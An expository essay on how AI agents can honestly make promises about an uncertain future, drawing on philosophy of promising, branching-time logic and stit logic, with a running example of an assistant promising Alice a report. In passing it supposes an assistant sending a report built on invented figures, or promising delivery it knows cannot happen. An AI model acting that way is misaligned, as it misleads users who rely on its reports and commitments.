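# How AI agents should make and keep commitments about an open future

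## What a commitment is, and why an AI agent's future is open

An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to carry out tasks with tools such as email, files and calendars. Suppose that on Monday Alice asks an agent for the sales report, but the figures have not come in yet. The agent tells her it will send the report on Friday if the figures have arrived, and Alice plans her week around that. A commitment binds whoever makes it, by their own word or plan, to act in a certain way later. A promise is a commitment that one party, the promisor, makes to another, the promisee, by telling them.

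That sentence raises more questions coming from an AI agent than from a human colleague, because the program that wrote it stops running once it finishes its reply, and whatever runs on Friday may have no record of the conversation.

### Prediction, intention and promise

"I will send it on Friday" can be a prediction that the report will probably go out. It can also express an intention, a plan that the speaker has made and may still revise. Or it can be a promise, in which case the speaker owes Alice the report.

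The philosopher David Owens distinguishes predictions, announced decisions and promises by what the speaker owes afterwards. In the main example of *A simple theory of promising* (Owens, 2006), someone is hiring a coach to take people to an anti-war demonstration on Saturday and wants to know whether to keep a seat for a friend. On Friday the friend has not decided, but predicts that he will come. He owes the organiser sincerity, a prediction that fits his evidence, and a warning if he finds out that he will not be there, but he does not have to come. If Saturday's newspaper persuades him that the war is justified, he only has to call her in time. Much the same holds if he has decided to come and merely says so. Only a promise would oblige him to go, and a warning would not release him from it. So if the assistant only predicted that the report would go out, Alice can ask for no more than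 a note on Thursday that it will be late. If the assistant promised, the note is better than silence, but she can still ask for the report.

Greater confidence does not turn a prediction into a promise. Owens imagines a guest who reassures a rival that he will miss a party, because his doctor expects a vaccine to keep him in bed for two days. The doctor's forecast is a better basis for prediction than anyone's intentions. Yet if the doctor is wrong, the guest is free to go, perhaps after warning the rival. If he had instead reassured the rival by saying that he intended to stay away, he might have had to do so. Similarly, an operator might find that an AI assistant delivers 99% of its reports on time. That would be excellent evidence that Alice will get her report on time, but it would not give her a claim to it.

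A speaker can also keep an intention from becoming a promise by saying that it isn't one. "I have decided to go, and you should plan on it, but I'm not promising" makes sense, and the listener may still rely on it. A prediction can't be qualified in this way, because adding "but don't count on it" only makes the prediction weaker.

On Owens's account, a promise gives Alice the right to decide whether to hold the assistant to Friday or let it off. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart made a similar point in 1955, writing that the promisee gets "a temporary authority or sovereignty" over one specific matter (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Promises*, 2008). Promissory obligations are unusual among moral duties in that people take them on voluntarily and owe them only to the person they promised. David Hume found it mysterious that a form of words could create a duty at all,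 and compared it to transubstantiation.

Philosophers still disagree about where the duty to keep a promise comes from, and the answer affects whether a machine can make one. T. M. Scanlon derives the duty from people's interest in being able to rely on what they expect others to do, and a chatbot's sentence can plainly raise expectations. Owens thinks that promisors must intend to take on the obligation, and it is much less clear that a language model can do that. Patrick Atiyah held that it is enough to behave in a way that others can reasonably take to show such an intention, which would make it easier for an assistant's words to count as a promise.

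### The tree of possible futures

Logicians often picture an open future as a tree. Saul Kripke sketched the idea in a letter to Arthur Prior in September 1958, and Prior developed it through the 1960s. The tree consists of moments, each representing the state of the whole world at an instant. A history is a path through the tree from past to future, representing one complete course of events.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Branching Time* (2025) defines a tree as a set of moments ordered by a relation *m* ≺ *m′*, read "*m* comes before *m′*". No moment comes before itself. If *m* comes before *m′* and *m′* before *m″*, then *m* comes before *m″*. For any two moments, some moment stands in the order with both of them, so the tree is connected. If two different moments both come before a third, then one of the two comes before the other, so every moment has a single past and paths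 can split only towards the future. A history is a line of moments into which no further moment would fit.

At least four kinds of history pass through the moment on Monday at which the assistant replies to Alice:

- The data arrive by Friday and the assistant sends the report.
- The data arrive and it sends nothing.
- The data do not arrive and it sends nothing.
- The data do not arrive and it sends a report anyway, built on old or invented figures.

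A statement is settled at a moment if it is true on every history that passes through that moment. On Monday, it is settled that Alice asked for the report, but not whether the data will arrive, so their arrival is a future contingent. Fewer histories remain possible as the week goes on. If the data arrive on Wednesday, every history that passes through Thursday includes their arrival. Logicians disagree about whether "I will send it" is already true or false on Monday, when the report gets sent on some histories and not on others.

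An open future is different from a future that someone merely does not know. Suppose the data arrived in a shared folder early on Monday and the assistant has not looked there. It cannot tell Alice whether the data are there, but the matter is already settled. Nuel Belnap, Michael Perloff and Ming Xu, who built a theory of agency on these trees, stress that the branches stand for objective possibilities and not for what might be so "for all one knows". An assistant that only lacks information should check the folder, but if the matter is still open, checking does not help, and the assistant has to wait or attach a condition to what it says.

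Prior believed that the universe itself is indeterministic. One can use the tree without sharing this belief, since it can represent the possible developments of any system, including a small one made up of Alice, the assistant, the data supplier and the company that runs the software. Belnap and his co-authors also admitted that a moment covering the whole world at an instant is a Newtonian idealisation, though a worthwhile one.

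### How a language-model agent runs

A language model takes in text and produces text. Developers turn it into an agent by adding a harness, a program that calls the model in a loop and carries out the tool calls the model writes. Anthropic runs such agents for its customers through a service called Managed Agents. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* explains that the service keeps the harness separate from the session, a stored log of everything that has happened in one continuous run. When a harness crashes, a new one reads the log and resumes from the last event, so even within one session the agent's continuity depends on the log rather than on any particular harness process.

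The model computes nothing between calls. *Empty Commitments* (Tang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a chatbot that offers a reminder for tomorrow, although it will not run again until the user writes. The model also does not store the conversation. According to Anthropic's *Using the Messages API*, the developer's software by default sends the full history with each request, and the developer can write the earlier assistant messages by hand. An assistant that later "remembers" its promise is therefore reading text supplied by a program, and that text could omit the promise or include one that no model made.

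A model's output can vary even when the input text is identical. For each next token (a word or a piece of one), the model produces a probability for every candidate, and the software picks one at random. Developers can often set a parameter called temperature to zero, so that the software always takes the likeliest token. Two runs should then agree, but often they do not. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, from the AI company Thinking Machines, traces the differences to rounding. Computers round their sums, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. The order depends on how many requests the server is processing together, so other people's requests can change the answer Alice gets. The paper adds that the server would produce the same output if it received exactly the same set of requests. This part of the variation is therefore open only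 if the other customers' requests are left out of the description. Users of Anthropic's current API cannot set the temperature to zero, because the company removed the setting in the October 2026 version, as Anthropic's *Model deprecations* records.

A developer has to arrange for an agent to have memory between sessions. According to Anthropic's *Using agent memory*, each session starts with a fresh context by default, and any state the agent built up is gone when the session ends. Anthropic keeps the old transcript until the customer deletes it, but the next session does not begin with it. To carry information over, the developer attaches a memory store, a folder of text documents that the agent reads and edits like other files. Monday's promise can reach Friday through a memory store only if the Monday session has a store it can write to and the assistant writes the promise down. The developer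 must then attach the same store to the Friday session, which is possible only when the session starts, and the assistant must read it. The developer can change or delete the entry between the two sessions.

One very long session would avoid the handover, but it can lose details too. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once (its context window), so harnesses often replace older messages with a summary. Anthropic's engineers acknowledge that it is hard to know in advance which details later turns will need. The summary could easily drop a half-sentence about Friday.

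Something also has to start the run on Friday. Anthropic's customers can schedule an agent to run at set times, and the example in Anthropic's *Scheduled deployments* is a job that runs every Friday at 8 p.m. New York time. Each scheduled run starts a new session, according to Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents*. If the service refuses to open a session because the customer has sent too many requests, it does not retry, and a weekly job waits until the following week. If somebody pauses the schedule on Thursday and resumes it on Saturday, the service does not make up Friday's run.

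Several copies of a model can work at once. Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026), in *Claude's Constitution*, Anthropic's published account of how it wants its models to behave, note that Claude "can run as multiple instances simultaneously" and that one instance may hand out work to others. According to Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents*, several agents can share a memory store, with a log of which agent and session wrote each entry. If three instances all read "send Alice the report" on Friday morning and there is no rule for claiming the job, Alice might get three copies, or none because each instance left it to the others.

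The last source of change is the operator, the company or person that deploys the agent and sets its tools and rules. Askell and colleagues ask Claude to treat an operator's instructions roughly as an employee treats a manager's, and to assume that users may not be able to see them. On Wednesday the operator could forbid the assistant to email financial data without Alice knowing.

The model an agent runs on can change too. Anthropic gives at least 60 days' notice before it retires a publicly released model, and requests to that model fail once it is retired. Anthropic retired Claude Sonnet 4.5 on Monday, November 30, 2026. If an assistant running on that model had promised the week before to deliver a report on Friday, December 4, it could have done so only if its operator had moved it to another model in time. Sometimes the model changes without the operator doing anything. Databricks,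 which hosts other companies' models, redirects requests for some retired models to a compatible replacement for a limited period, so a newer model may write Friday's report under the old name.

### Where the openness comes from

Some of what is open on Monday depends on events outside the agent. The supplier may send the data late, Alice may stop needing the report, or the mail server may be down. A person who made the same promise would face the same uncertainties.

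Another part of this openness comes from the agent's own later choices. Suppose the data arrive on Thursday with one region missing. In Friday's run, the assistant has to judge whether they "have arrived", and then whether to send the report or put some newer request first. Promises address this kind of openness. Joseph Raz, another philosopher of law, described promises and decisions as ways of opening up some options by closing others, "normatively speaking". The qualification matters because a promise does not make any future impossible. It is as possible as before that the data arrive and the assistant sends nothing, but because of the promise, Alice would then have a complaint.

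The rest comes from the deployment, which determines whether anything runs on Friday and with which model, memory, tools and instructions. Sampling belongs partly to the deployment and partly to the agent's choices, since the random draw helps determine what the agent does, while the traffic on the server is unrelated to the agent.

The assistant's condition, "if the data have arrived", covers one uncertainty about the world but leaves out the deployment. A colleague who promises a report also leaves out conditions such as "unless I fall ill". But much of an agent's deployment is fixed, or could be, when it makes the promise. If it has the tools, it could create a scheduled task and write the promise to a memory store in the same turn. The operator could keep the software stable until Friday, and Anthropic's scheduled deployments already stay on one version of an agent when the developer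 changes it. But if there is no scheduler and nobody to start the assistant on Friday, no branch of the tree contains a Friday email from it. Tang and colleagues call such a promise an empty commitment. They also observe that developers describe a model's tools to it but almost never tell it whether it will run again, so the assistant may be making its promise without the information it needs to know whether it can keep it.

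Alice's case leaves four questions. The first is what the assistant said on Monday, when it was not yet settled whether it would send the report. The second is who is bound by the promise, since Monday's session has ended and a different model may be answering by Friday. The third is what may change the promise. Late data, a message from Alice that she no longer needs the report, and an order from the operator are different events, and they need not all cancel the obligation. The fourth is how anyone could test whether such promises are reliable. The promise covers every way the week might go, but Alice sees only one, so receiving the report on Friday gives her little evidence of what the assistant would have done if the data had come in late on Thursday night.

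## What "I will" says when the future is not settled

In chapter 9 of *On Interpretation*, Aristotle asked whether "There will be a sea battle tomorrow" is already true or false today. If it is, the admirals seem to have nothing left to decide. "I will send the report on Friday" raises the same puzzle, but here the speaker's own choices are supposed to help decide what happens.

### The sea battle

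In *Future Contingents and the Assertion Problem*, Santelli (2017) reconstructs the argument from three premises: the sentence about the battle is either true or false; if it is true, the battle is necessary; and if it is false, the battle is impossible. The battle is therefore either necessary or impossible, where "necessary" means settled.

Medieval logicians had a reason for moving from "true" to "necessary", a step that looks like a plain mistake. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Future Contingents* gives a version of their argument based on the work of Richard of Lavenham, who wrote around 1380. Applied to Alice's report, it runs as follows. Suppose the report will go out on Friday. Then it was already true last Sunday that the report would go out in five days. Nobody can now change what was true last Sunday, so nobody can now prevent Friday's email. The same reasoning applies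 if the report will not go out. One or the other will happen, so the outcome is already settled.

Anyone who believes in an open future has to reject one of these steps. On the usual reading, Aristotle denied that the sentence is true or false today. Lavenham followed William of Ockham in denying that every truth about the past is fixed. "It was true on Sunday that the report would go out" is in the past tense, but whether it is true depends on what happens on Friday. Philosophers now call this a soft fact, while the fact that Alice asked for the report is a hard fact.

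In the 1920s the Polish logician Jan Łukasiewicz tried adding a third truth value, "undetermined". In his truth tables, if "there will be a battle" is undetermined, then "either there will be a battle or there will not" is undetermined too, even though it seems plainly true. MacFarlane shows in *Future Contingents and Relative Truth* that different tables would not help. If "there will be a battle" and "there will be an eclipse" are both undetermined, any table must give "battle or no battle" the same value as "battle or no eclipse", although only the first is certain. Later accounts therefore use the histories themselves.

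### Seven accounts on one tree

A tree with three histories is enough to compare them. The data either arrive on Wednesday or do not, and the assistant either sends the report on Friday or does not.

- *h1*: the data arrive and the assistant sends the report.
- *h2*: the data arrive and the assistant sends nothing.
- *h3*: the data do not arrive and the assistant sends nothing.

The assistant actually told Alice that it would send the report if the data had arrived. This condition sets *h3* aside but leaves both *h1* and *h2*, so the puzzle remains. The sentence without the condition, "I will send the report on Friday", is easier to follow.

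Arthur Prior worked out two readings of "will" in the 1960s. In the reading he called Ockhamist, a sentence has a truth value only at a moment paired with a history through it. "It will be that *p*" is true at *m*/*h* if *p* is true at some later moment on *h*. The assistant's sentence is therefore true at Monday/*h1* and false at Monday/*h2* and Monday/*h3*. This makes "will" stronger than "might" and weaker than "must", as in ordinary speech. But Monday lies on all three histories, and the account doesn't specify which one to use. Malpass (2016), in *Between Ockhamism and the Thin Red Line*, calls this arrangement democratic and objects that it leaves out the fact that events will eventually single out one history.

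Prior preferred the reading he named after C. S. Peirce. On this reading, "it will be that *p*" is true at a moment only if every history through that moment contains a later moment at which *p* is true. He chose it because he thought that if something is the work of a free agent, "it wasn't going to be the case until that agent decided that it was". On Monday "I will send it" is false because of *h2* and *h3*, and "I will not send it" is false because of *h1*. A Peircean must therefore distinguish "I will not send it" from "it is not the case that I will send it", which is true, but few English speakers hear any difference. The reading also allows the report to go out on Friday even though it was false on Monday that it would.

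Patrick Todd has recently defended the view that all future contingents are false, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy classes as a variant of Prior's view. He argues that if no future exists yet, and none of the possible futures is the actual one, nothing makes "I will send it" true. On this view, an event can happen even though it was not true beforehand that it would, which Todd regards as an advantage.

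Richmond Thomason's supervaluationism (1970) combines the Ockhamist values across histories. A sentence is true at a moment if it is true on every history through that moment, false if it is false on every one, and otherwise neither. On Monday, "I will send it" is neither true nor false. Yet "either I will send it or I will not" is true, because one half or the other is true on each history. Thomason keeps this obvious truth, which Łukasiewicz lost, but he must accept that an "or" sentence can be true when neither of its halves is.

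Other philosophers mark one history as the actual one, as if with a thin red line. The assistant's sentence is then true on Monday if it is true on the marked history, though people can find out which history that is only by waiting. Ockham believed in a single true future, known to God, so he was closer to this view than to what is now called Ockhamism. Prior's first version of the Ockhamist model, in 1966, also had "a single designated route", according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Future Contingents*, but he dropped that route a year later.

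MacFarlane starts from two intuitions that seem to conflict. On Monday nothing favours *h1* over *h2*, so it seems wrong to call the assistant's sentence true or false. On Friday, with the report in her inbox, Alice can reasonably say that what the assistant told her on Monday was true. He keeps both intuitions by making truth depend on the moment from which someone assesses the sentence as well as the moment of speaking. A sentence said at *u* is true as assessed from *a* if it is true at *u* on every history that passes through *a*. The assistant's sentence is neither true nor false as assessed from Monday. If the data arrive on Wednesday, it is still neither, because *h1* and *h2* both remain possible. If the data do not arrive, it is false from then on.

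Cariani, in *The Modal Future*, compares "the water will boil" with "the water would have boiled if you had turned on the stove". With Paolo Santorio, he adapted Robert Stalnaker's theory of conditionals, which evaluates a conditional at one selected possibility rather than all of them. In the resulting selection semantics, "will" selects one of the histories still open, and it selects the speaker's own history if that is among them. The assistant's sentence is true if the assistant's history turns out to be *h1*. This resembles the thin red line, but the single history comes from the meaning of "will", which leaves open whether the world already contains a fact about which history that is.

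| Account | "I will send the report on Friday" is true on Monday if the report goes out on Friday … | Value on Monday | Monday's value as judged on Friday, once the report has gone out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ockhamist | on the history under consideration | true on *h1*, false on *h2* and *h3* | true on *h1* |
| Peircean | on every history through Monday | false | false |
| All false (Todd) | on the one actual future, which does not exist | false | false |
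| Supervaluationist | on every history through Monday (false if on none) | neither | neither |
| Thin red line | on the marked history | true if the line follows *h1*, otherwise false | true if *h1* is the marked history |
| Relativist (MacFarlane) | on every history through the moment of assessment | neither | true |
| Selection (Cariani) | on the selected history | true or false, depending on which history is selected | true |

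### Can one history already be the actual one?

The thin red line is the simplest answer to Alice's question about whether the assistant's sentence was true. Nuel Belnap and Mitchell Green named the idea in a 1994 paper in which they argued against it.

One objection, which MacFarlane shares, is that the line closes the future. If the line follows *h1*, someone looking at the whole tree from outside could see on Monday that an email will follow. *h2* and *h3* would then be possible only in the sense that Alice and the assistant do not know they won't happen. Øhrstrøm, in *In Defence of the Thin Red Line*, replies that the view is consistent because a sentence can be true without being settled. It can be true that the report will go out and still be possible that it won't. The disagreement is over whether a truth about Friday needs something in Monday's world to make it true. Øhrstrøm concedes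 that it is hard to say what singles out the marked history, but he thinks the rival accounts have stranger consequences.

Belnap and Green also argued that one line is not enough, because people talk about what will happen in situations that may never arise. The assistant might say, "The data will be here on Wednesday. They might not be, and then I will write to you on Thursday, though I could forget." If the line runs through the data's arrival, the promise to write concerns a moment off the line, and that moment needs its own line. So every moment *m* must have a line, TRL(*m*). Belnap and Green required that each moment lie on its own line, and that an earlier moment always have the same line as a later one. But then every moment that could follow Monday lies on Monday's line, and the tree has no branches. Øhrstrøm answers that the lines need to agree only when the later moment lies on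 the earlier moment's line. Belnap later accepted this weaker condition as a plausible alternative.

The weaker condition has an odd result. Suppose Monday's line follows *h3*, where the data never arrive. If the data had arrived and the assistant had sent the report, it would have been false that the assistant had been going to send it. Torben Braüner, Per Hasle and Øhrstrøm fixed this by making truth relative to a history again, and by counting a history as possible only if it follows the line of every later moment on it. Their fix has an odd result too. Suppose Monday's line follows *h3*, and the line from the Wednesday on which the data arrive follows *h2*. Then *h1* does not count as possible on Monday, although sending the report would become possible on that Wednesday. Øhrstrøm accepts that new possibilities can appear like this. Malpass thinks this gives up too much, because someone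 could truly call an event impossible and then watch it happen.

Malpass and Jacek Wawer proposed keeping a single line and using Thomason's rule everywhere else. On that proposal, if the data do not arrive, there is no answer to whether the assistant would have sent the report if they had. The thin red line view thus avoids inconsistency, but it can leave claims about situations that do not come about without an answer, and contingency plans consist of such claims.

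### Asserting what is not yet true

Many philosophers hold that one should assert only what is true. Santelli shows how this rule creates the assertion problem for an open future. If "it will rain tomorrow" is false today, or neither true nor false, then every weather forecast and delivery date breaks the rule, yet people give them all the time and nobody objects. Knowledge raises a related problem, because if only truths can be known, then nobody on Monday knows anything about what is still open, however good their evidence. Hattiangadi and Besson, in *The Open Future, Bivalence and Assertion*, add that denying a truth value to sentences about what is still open does not fit the ordinary idea of an open future either.

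A weaker rule, "assert nothing false", would not solve the supervaluationist's problem. On Monday neither "I will send it" nor "I will not send it" is false, so the rule would permit the assistant to say either.

Belnap answers by comparing "I will send it" to "*x* is brindle", which has no truth value until someone says what *x* stands for. A person who merely utters "*x* is brindle" has asserted nothing. "I will send it" also has no truth value until a history is given, but the passage of time will supply one. Belnap's *(Some) papers and publications* summarises the resulting theory as one of "double time references", because it refers to both the time of speaking and the time of judging. To judge at a later moment, say Friday evening, what the assistant said on Monday, one considers only the histories that pass through that later moment. If the sentence was true at Monday on all of them,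 the speaker is vindicated. If it was false on all of them, the speaker was wrong. If it was true on some and false on others, the verdict has to wait.

MacFarlane uses nearly the same rule to define truth. Belnap uses it to explain what people do when they assert, promise, order, advise and bet. McConaughey and Rahman, in *Vindicating the Future*, describe the approach as pragmatist. It works best for betting. If a colleague bets Alice ten pounds on Monday that the report will come on Friday, the sentence doesn't have to be true on Monday as long as they agree on how Friday's outcome will determine who pays.

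Santelli argues that Thomason, Belnap and MacFarlane all fail to explain why people are so comfortable asserting future contingents, and concludes that only the thin red line explains it. Belnap's account does leave a gap. Alice can use it on Friday to judge what the assistant said on Monday, but it gives the assistant no reason on Monday to say "I will" rather than "I will not", since each would be vindicated on some history. The assistant needs other reasons for its choice, such as the odds or its own plans.

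### "There is a 70% chance that I will"

Suppose the data have an 80% chance of arriving, and that if they do, the assistant has an 87.5% chance of sending the report. Then *h1* has a chance of 70%, *h2* of 10% and *h3* of 20%. It seems that an honest assistant should say, "There is a 70% chance that I will send the report on Friday." A theory of "will" ought to count that statement as correct.

The Ockhamist can calculate the probability of "I will send it" by adding up the chances of the histories on which it is true. It is true only on *h1*, so the probability is 70%.

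The Peircean account does badly here because the report does not go out on every history. "I will send it" is therefore false on Monday, and anyone who knows the tree should give it zero credence. The same is true of "I will not send it", and Todd's view has the same result. Cariani calls this the zero credence problem. A defender could say that the 70% is the probability of the event of sending, not of the sentence "I will send it". That gives Alice the right number, but only by reading the sentence in a way that its grammar does not suggest.

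Supervaluationists face a milder version of this problem. In Thomason's sense, there is no chance that "I will send it" is true on Monday, because it would have to be true on all three histories. Supervaluationists can still add up the chances of the histories on which it is Ockhamist-true, but that total is not the chance of truth as they define it. A relativist can take the 70% as the chance that the sentence will count as true when someone assesses it on Friday, which is close to what forecasters seem to mean.

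The thin red line and selection semantics both handle the case easily, because the 70% is the chance that the marked or selected history is *h1*. Cariani illustrates the appeal of this with two fair coins. Someone is about to flip one, called Shiny. President Kennedy flipped the other, called Bright, in 1961 and left no record of how it landed. It seems reasonable to be about 50% confident that Shiny will land heads, and equally confident that Bright did. If "will" meant "inevitably will", as the Peircean reading holds, we should have zero confidence that Shiny will land heads. The example is strong evidence against that reading as an account of ordinary English, but it does not show that one of the possible futures is already actual.

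### What an honest assistant may say

On all of these accounts, "It is settled that I will send the report" is false on Monday, so an assistant that guarantees delivery is wrong. The accounts differ in how they evaluate the plain "I will send it".

If Prior's Peircean reading or Todd's view is correct, "I will send it" is false as a statement about Friday, so the assistant should state its plan or the chance that the report will go out. A supervaluationist assistant that asserts only truths may say that it either will or will not send the report, which is of little use to Alice. On the thin red line or selection semantics, "I will send it" may well be true, and whether the assistant is honest in saying it depends on how good its evidence is. If the chance of failure is 30%, it should give the odds. On Belnap's or MacFarlane's account, the assistant may say "I will send it" if it has good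 grounds and accepts that what happens on Friday will determine whether it was right. The Ockhamist reading alone doesn't determine what the assistant should say, because it leaves the choice of history open.

A promise avoids most of this difficulty. Belnap reports promises in the form "a1 promised a2 to make 'A' true", where A could be "I will send the report on Friday". The sentence need not be true already when the assistant makes the promise, and if it were already settled, there would be little point in promising. If events follow *h2*, the sentence turns out false, and the assistant has broken the promise it made on Monday. If the assistant never meant to send the report, or knew that nothing would run on Friday, it deceived Alice on Monday, even if somebody restarts it by chance and the report goes out.

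The assistant can also give the odds and make a promise in the same message, because they concern different things. Of the 30% chance that Alice gets no report, 20 points come from the supplier and 10 from what happens after the data arrive. A promise conditional on the data covers only the second part, which includes the assistant's own choices. Logicians of agency study such choices with a "seeing to it that" operator and treat a promise as adopting a strategy. The assistant could honestly write to Alice: "There is about a 70% chance that you will have the report on Friday. If the data arrive, I promise to send it."

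## Promising as choosing a strategy in branching time

If you promise to send the report, you promise to do something, so a logic of promising has to distinguish between an agent making something happen and that thing merely happening. Logicians write the first as "α sees to it that Q", or "stit" for short, where α is an agent and Q can be any sentence.

Belnap (1991), in *Backwards and Forwards in the Modal Logic of Agency*, traces the idea to Anselm of Canterbury, who around 1100 analysed doing as making something be so or not be so. Brian Chellas developed the first such logic with an explicit semantics in 1969, to study commands. Most philosophers at the time followed Donald Davidson, who treated actions as a kind of event. Belnap objected that events, unlike sentences, have no negations, so Davidson's view makes it hard to say what it is to refrain from an action or to be forbidden one.

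On Belnap's view, promises, commands, plans and obligations are always about an agent doing something, even when the wording doesn't show it. "I promise that you will have the report on Friday" is short for "I promise to see to it that you have the report on Friday". It therefore matters who the agent is, as well as what happens.

### Choices as groups of histories

Belnap adds agents and their choices to the tree of moments and histories. At each moment, an agent's possible choices divide the histories through that moment into groups. Choosing narrows the future to one group, but the agent doesn't control which history in the group comes about. If the assistant chooses to send the report on Friday afternoon, the group includes histories in which Alice reads it that evening and others in which she leaves it until Monday.

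Khaitovich (2022), in *Neighbourhood semantics and axioms for strategic fragment of classical stit logic*, gives the standard definition. For an agent *i* and a moment *m*, the set Choice(*i*, *m*) divides the histories through *m* into groups that do not overlap and leave none out. Then:

"*i* sees to it that φ" is true at *m*/*h* if and only if φ is true at *m*/*h′* for every history *h′* in the same group as *h*.

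This rule alone is too permissive. Anything already settled is true on every history in every group, so the rule would imply that on Friday the assistant sees to it that Alice asked for the report on Monday. The deliberative stit, a version that Franz von Kutschera and John Horty proposed, therefore also requires φ to be false on at least one history through *m*, so an agent can't see to something that was going to happen anyway.

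Belnap and Michael Perloff's own version, the achievement stit, applies similar conditions to a past choice. An agent has seen to it that Q if the agent's earlier choice guaranteed that Q would be true by now, and Q might have been false if the agent had chosen differently.

The second condition also means that an agent who sees to something does not necessarily see to everything it implies. In Belnap's example, a person who sees to it that an injured man is bandaged does not see to it that anyone is injured. Likewise, the assistant can see to it that Alice receives a report on the supplier's figures without seeing to it that the figures exist.

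### Five ways the week could go

A tree for Alice's week needs room for the assistant's choices before Friday and for other people's choices. Suppose the data arrive on Tuesday or not at all. If they arrive, the assistant tidies its folder on Wednesday, and can keep the data or delete the only copy. On Friday morning a colleague of Alice's may use the data to write the report and send it to her. If the colleague does not, the assistant can send the report on Friday afternoon or leave it. To keep the tree small, assume that every email reaches Alice and nobody sends the report twice. Five histories then pass through Monday:

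- *Sent*: the data arrive, the assistant keeps them, and it sends the report on Friday afternoon.
- *Colleague first*: the data arrive, the assistant keeps them, and the colleague sends the report on Friday morning.
- *No data*: the data never arrive, and nobody sends a report.
- *Dropped*: the data arrive, the assistant keeps them, and it sends nothing on Friday.
- *Deleted*: the data arrive, the assistant deletes them on Wednesday, and no report is possible.

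If the data arrived, the assistant kept the data, and the colleague has sent nothing by Friday afternoon, only the histories *Sent* and *Dropped* are still possible, and each of the assistant's two choices contains one of them. Sending the report guarantees that Alice will have it, and not sending it guarantees that she won't, so on *Sent* the assistant sees to it that she has the report.

On Monday the assistant can't see to this, however firmly it promises. Belnap calls two histories undivided at a moment if they share a later moment, and he requires an agent's choices to keep undivided histories together, so nobody can make a choice today that arises only on Friday. All five histories pass through the same moment on Tuesday before the data arrive or fail to, so no choice on Monday can include *Sent* and exclude *Dropped*. The promise can affect whether Alice gets her report only through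 choices the assistant has yet to make.

### Promises, word-givings and strategies

*Facing the future* (Belnap, Perloff and Xu 2001) approaches promising first from stit theory and then from the theory of rights in Judith Jarvis Thomson's *The Realm of Rights* (1990).

Thomson begins with the wider notion of giving one's word. A speaker gives a listener their word that something is so when the speaker asserts it and invites the listener to rely on it, and the listener accepts. The listener then has a claim against the speaker that it be so. A promise is a case of giving one's word about what one will do. The assistant could also give Alice its word that an accountant has checked last quarter's figures, or that the supplier will deliver the data on Tuesday. Neither would be a promise, because neither is about the assistant's own conduct. But both would commit it to more than a prediction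 does, because on Thomson's account someone who gives their word infringes a claim if what they said turns out false.

Belnap and his co-authors give both promises and word-givings a strategic content, meaning that each commits the speaker to a way of choosing later. The two differ most clearly before the matter is settled. If the assistant has only given its word that the supplier will deliver on Tuesday, it does not have to help the supplier, but it has to act if the data don't arrive, perhaps by admitting this to Alice and finding her some older figures. If it has promised to send the report, it has to take the report into account in its choices from Monday onwards.

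A strategy specifies what an agent chooses at each later moment it might reach. Formally, a strategy for agent *i* is a function *s* on a set of moments, where *s*(*m*) is one of the groups in Choice(*i*, *m*). The strategy admits a history *h* if *h* belongs to *s*(*m*) at every moment *m* on *h* where *s* is defined. It guarantees an outcome from Monday if the outcome comes about on every history through Monday that it admits.

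In Alice's week the assistant has a real choice only on Wednesday and on Friday afternoon. Take the strategy

*s*(Wednesday) = keep the data, *s*(Friday afternoon) = send the report.

The choice for Wednesday rules out *Deleted*, and the choice for Friday rules out *Dropped*. The strategy admits *Sent*, *Colleague first* and *No data*, and on all three Alice has the report by Friday evening if the data arrive. The strategy therefore guarantees this result from Monday, which no single choice on Monday could do.

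This is also why the promise governs what the assistant does on Wednesday, although the words mention only Friday. Suppose the assistant adopted a strategy for Friday alone, "if I can send the report, I will". That strategy admits *Deleted*, because an assistant that deletes the data on Wednesday never reaches Friday's choice. It would have followed its strategy without sending the report. To guarantee that it sends the report, the assistant needs a strategy that also covers every earlier choice that could make sending it impossible.

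In a fuller tree, more than one strategy would keep the promise. The assistant could write the report on Tuesday evening or on Friday at noon, and send it as an attachment or a link. It may pick any strategy that guarantees the outcome, and switch between such strategies during the week. The promise also leaves it free in matters that do not affect the report, such as whose email it answers first on Thursday.

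### What becomes of the promise on each history

On Friday evening Alice can ask whether the words came true, whether the assistant made them come true, and what happened to the promise.

| History | Did "if the data arrive, I will send the report on Friday" come true? | Did the assistant see to it that Alice had the report? | What became of the promise, and when |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Sent* | Yes | Yes, on Friday afternoon | Kept on Friday afternoon |
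| *Colleague first* | No, although Alice has the report | No, the colleague did | Impossible to keep from Friday morning, if it was a promise that the assistant would provide the report |
| *No data* | Only in the sense that the condition failed | No | Lapsed on Tuesday |
| *Dropped* | No | No, it saw to it that she did not | Broken on Friday afternoon |
| *Deleted* | No | No, it saw to it on Wednesday that she would not | Impossible to keep from Wednesday, through the assistant's own choice |

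In *Colleague first*, it is settled by Friday afternoon that Alice has the report, so nothing the assistant does then can count as seeing to it that she has it. If the assistant and the colleague had both sent the report at the same moment, each would have seen to it, because either email would have been enough. Stit logic allows for this by requiring agents to be independent. As Khaitovich puts it, no agent's action at a moment can deprive another agent of a choice available at that same moment. The assistant can't stop the colleague from sending the report first, so it has no strategy that guarantees it will be the one to provide the report.

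Whether this matters depends on what the assistant promised. If it promised that Alice would have the report, she has it. If it promised to send the report itself, it could send a second copy in a larger tree that allows one, but few people would want an assistant to keep its word that way. The assistant could avoid the problem by writing on Monday, "If the data arrive, I promise that you will have the report by Friday evening, from me if nobody has sent it by then."

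Logicians could call the assistant's sentence true on *No data*, since an ordinary "if … then" sentence of logic is true whenever its first half is false. That seems a poor reason to praise the assistant. Belnap proposed another reading in a 1970 paper on conditional assertion. A speaker who says "if A, then B" asserts B if A is true and nothing if A is false. On that reading, the assistant's words were neither right nor wrong, which fits better with the idea that the promise lapsed.

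The assistant sends nothing on either *No data* or *Dropped*, but it refrains from sending only on *Dropped*. Stit logic can express the difference by putting one stit sentence inside another. Refraining from seeing to something means seeing to it that one does not see to it. In Belnap's example, you did not see to it that the moon hung high last night, but you did not bring about that failure either. On *Dropped*, the assistant had a choice on Friday afternoon that would have given Alice the report, and it chose the other. It had no such choice on *No data*.

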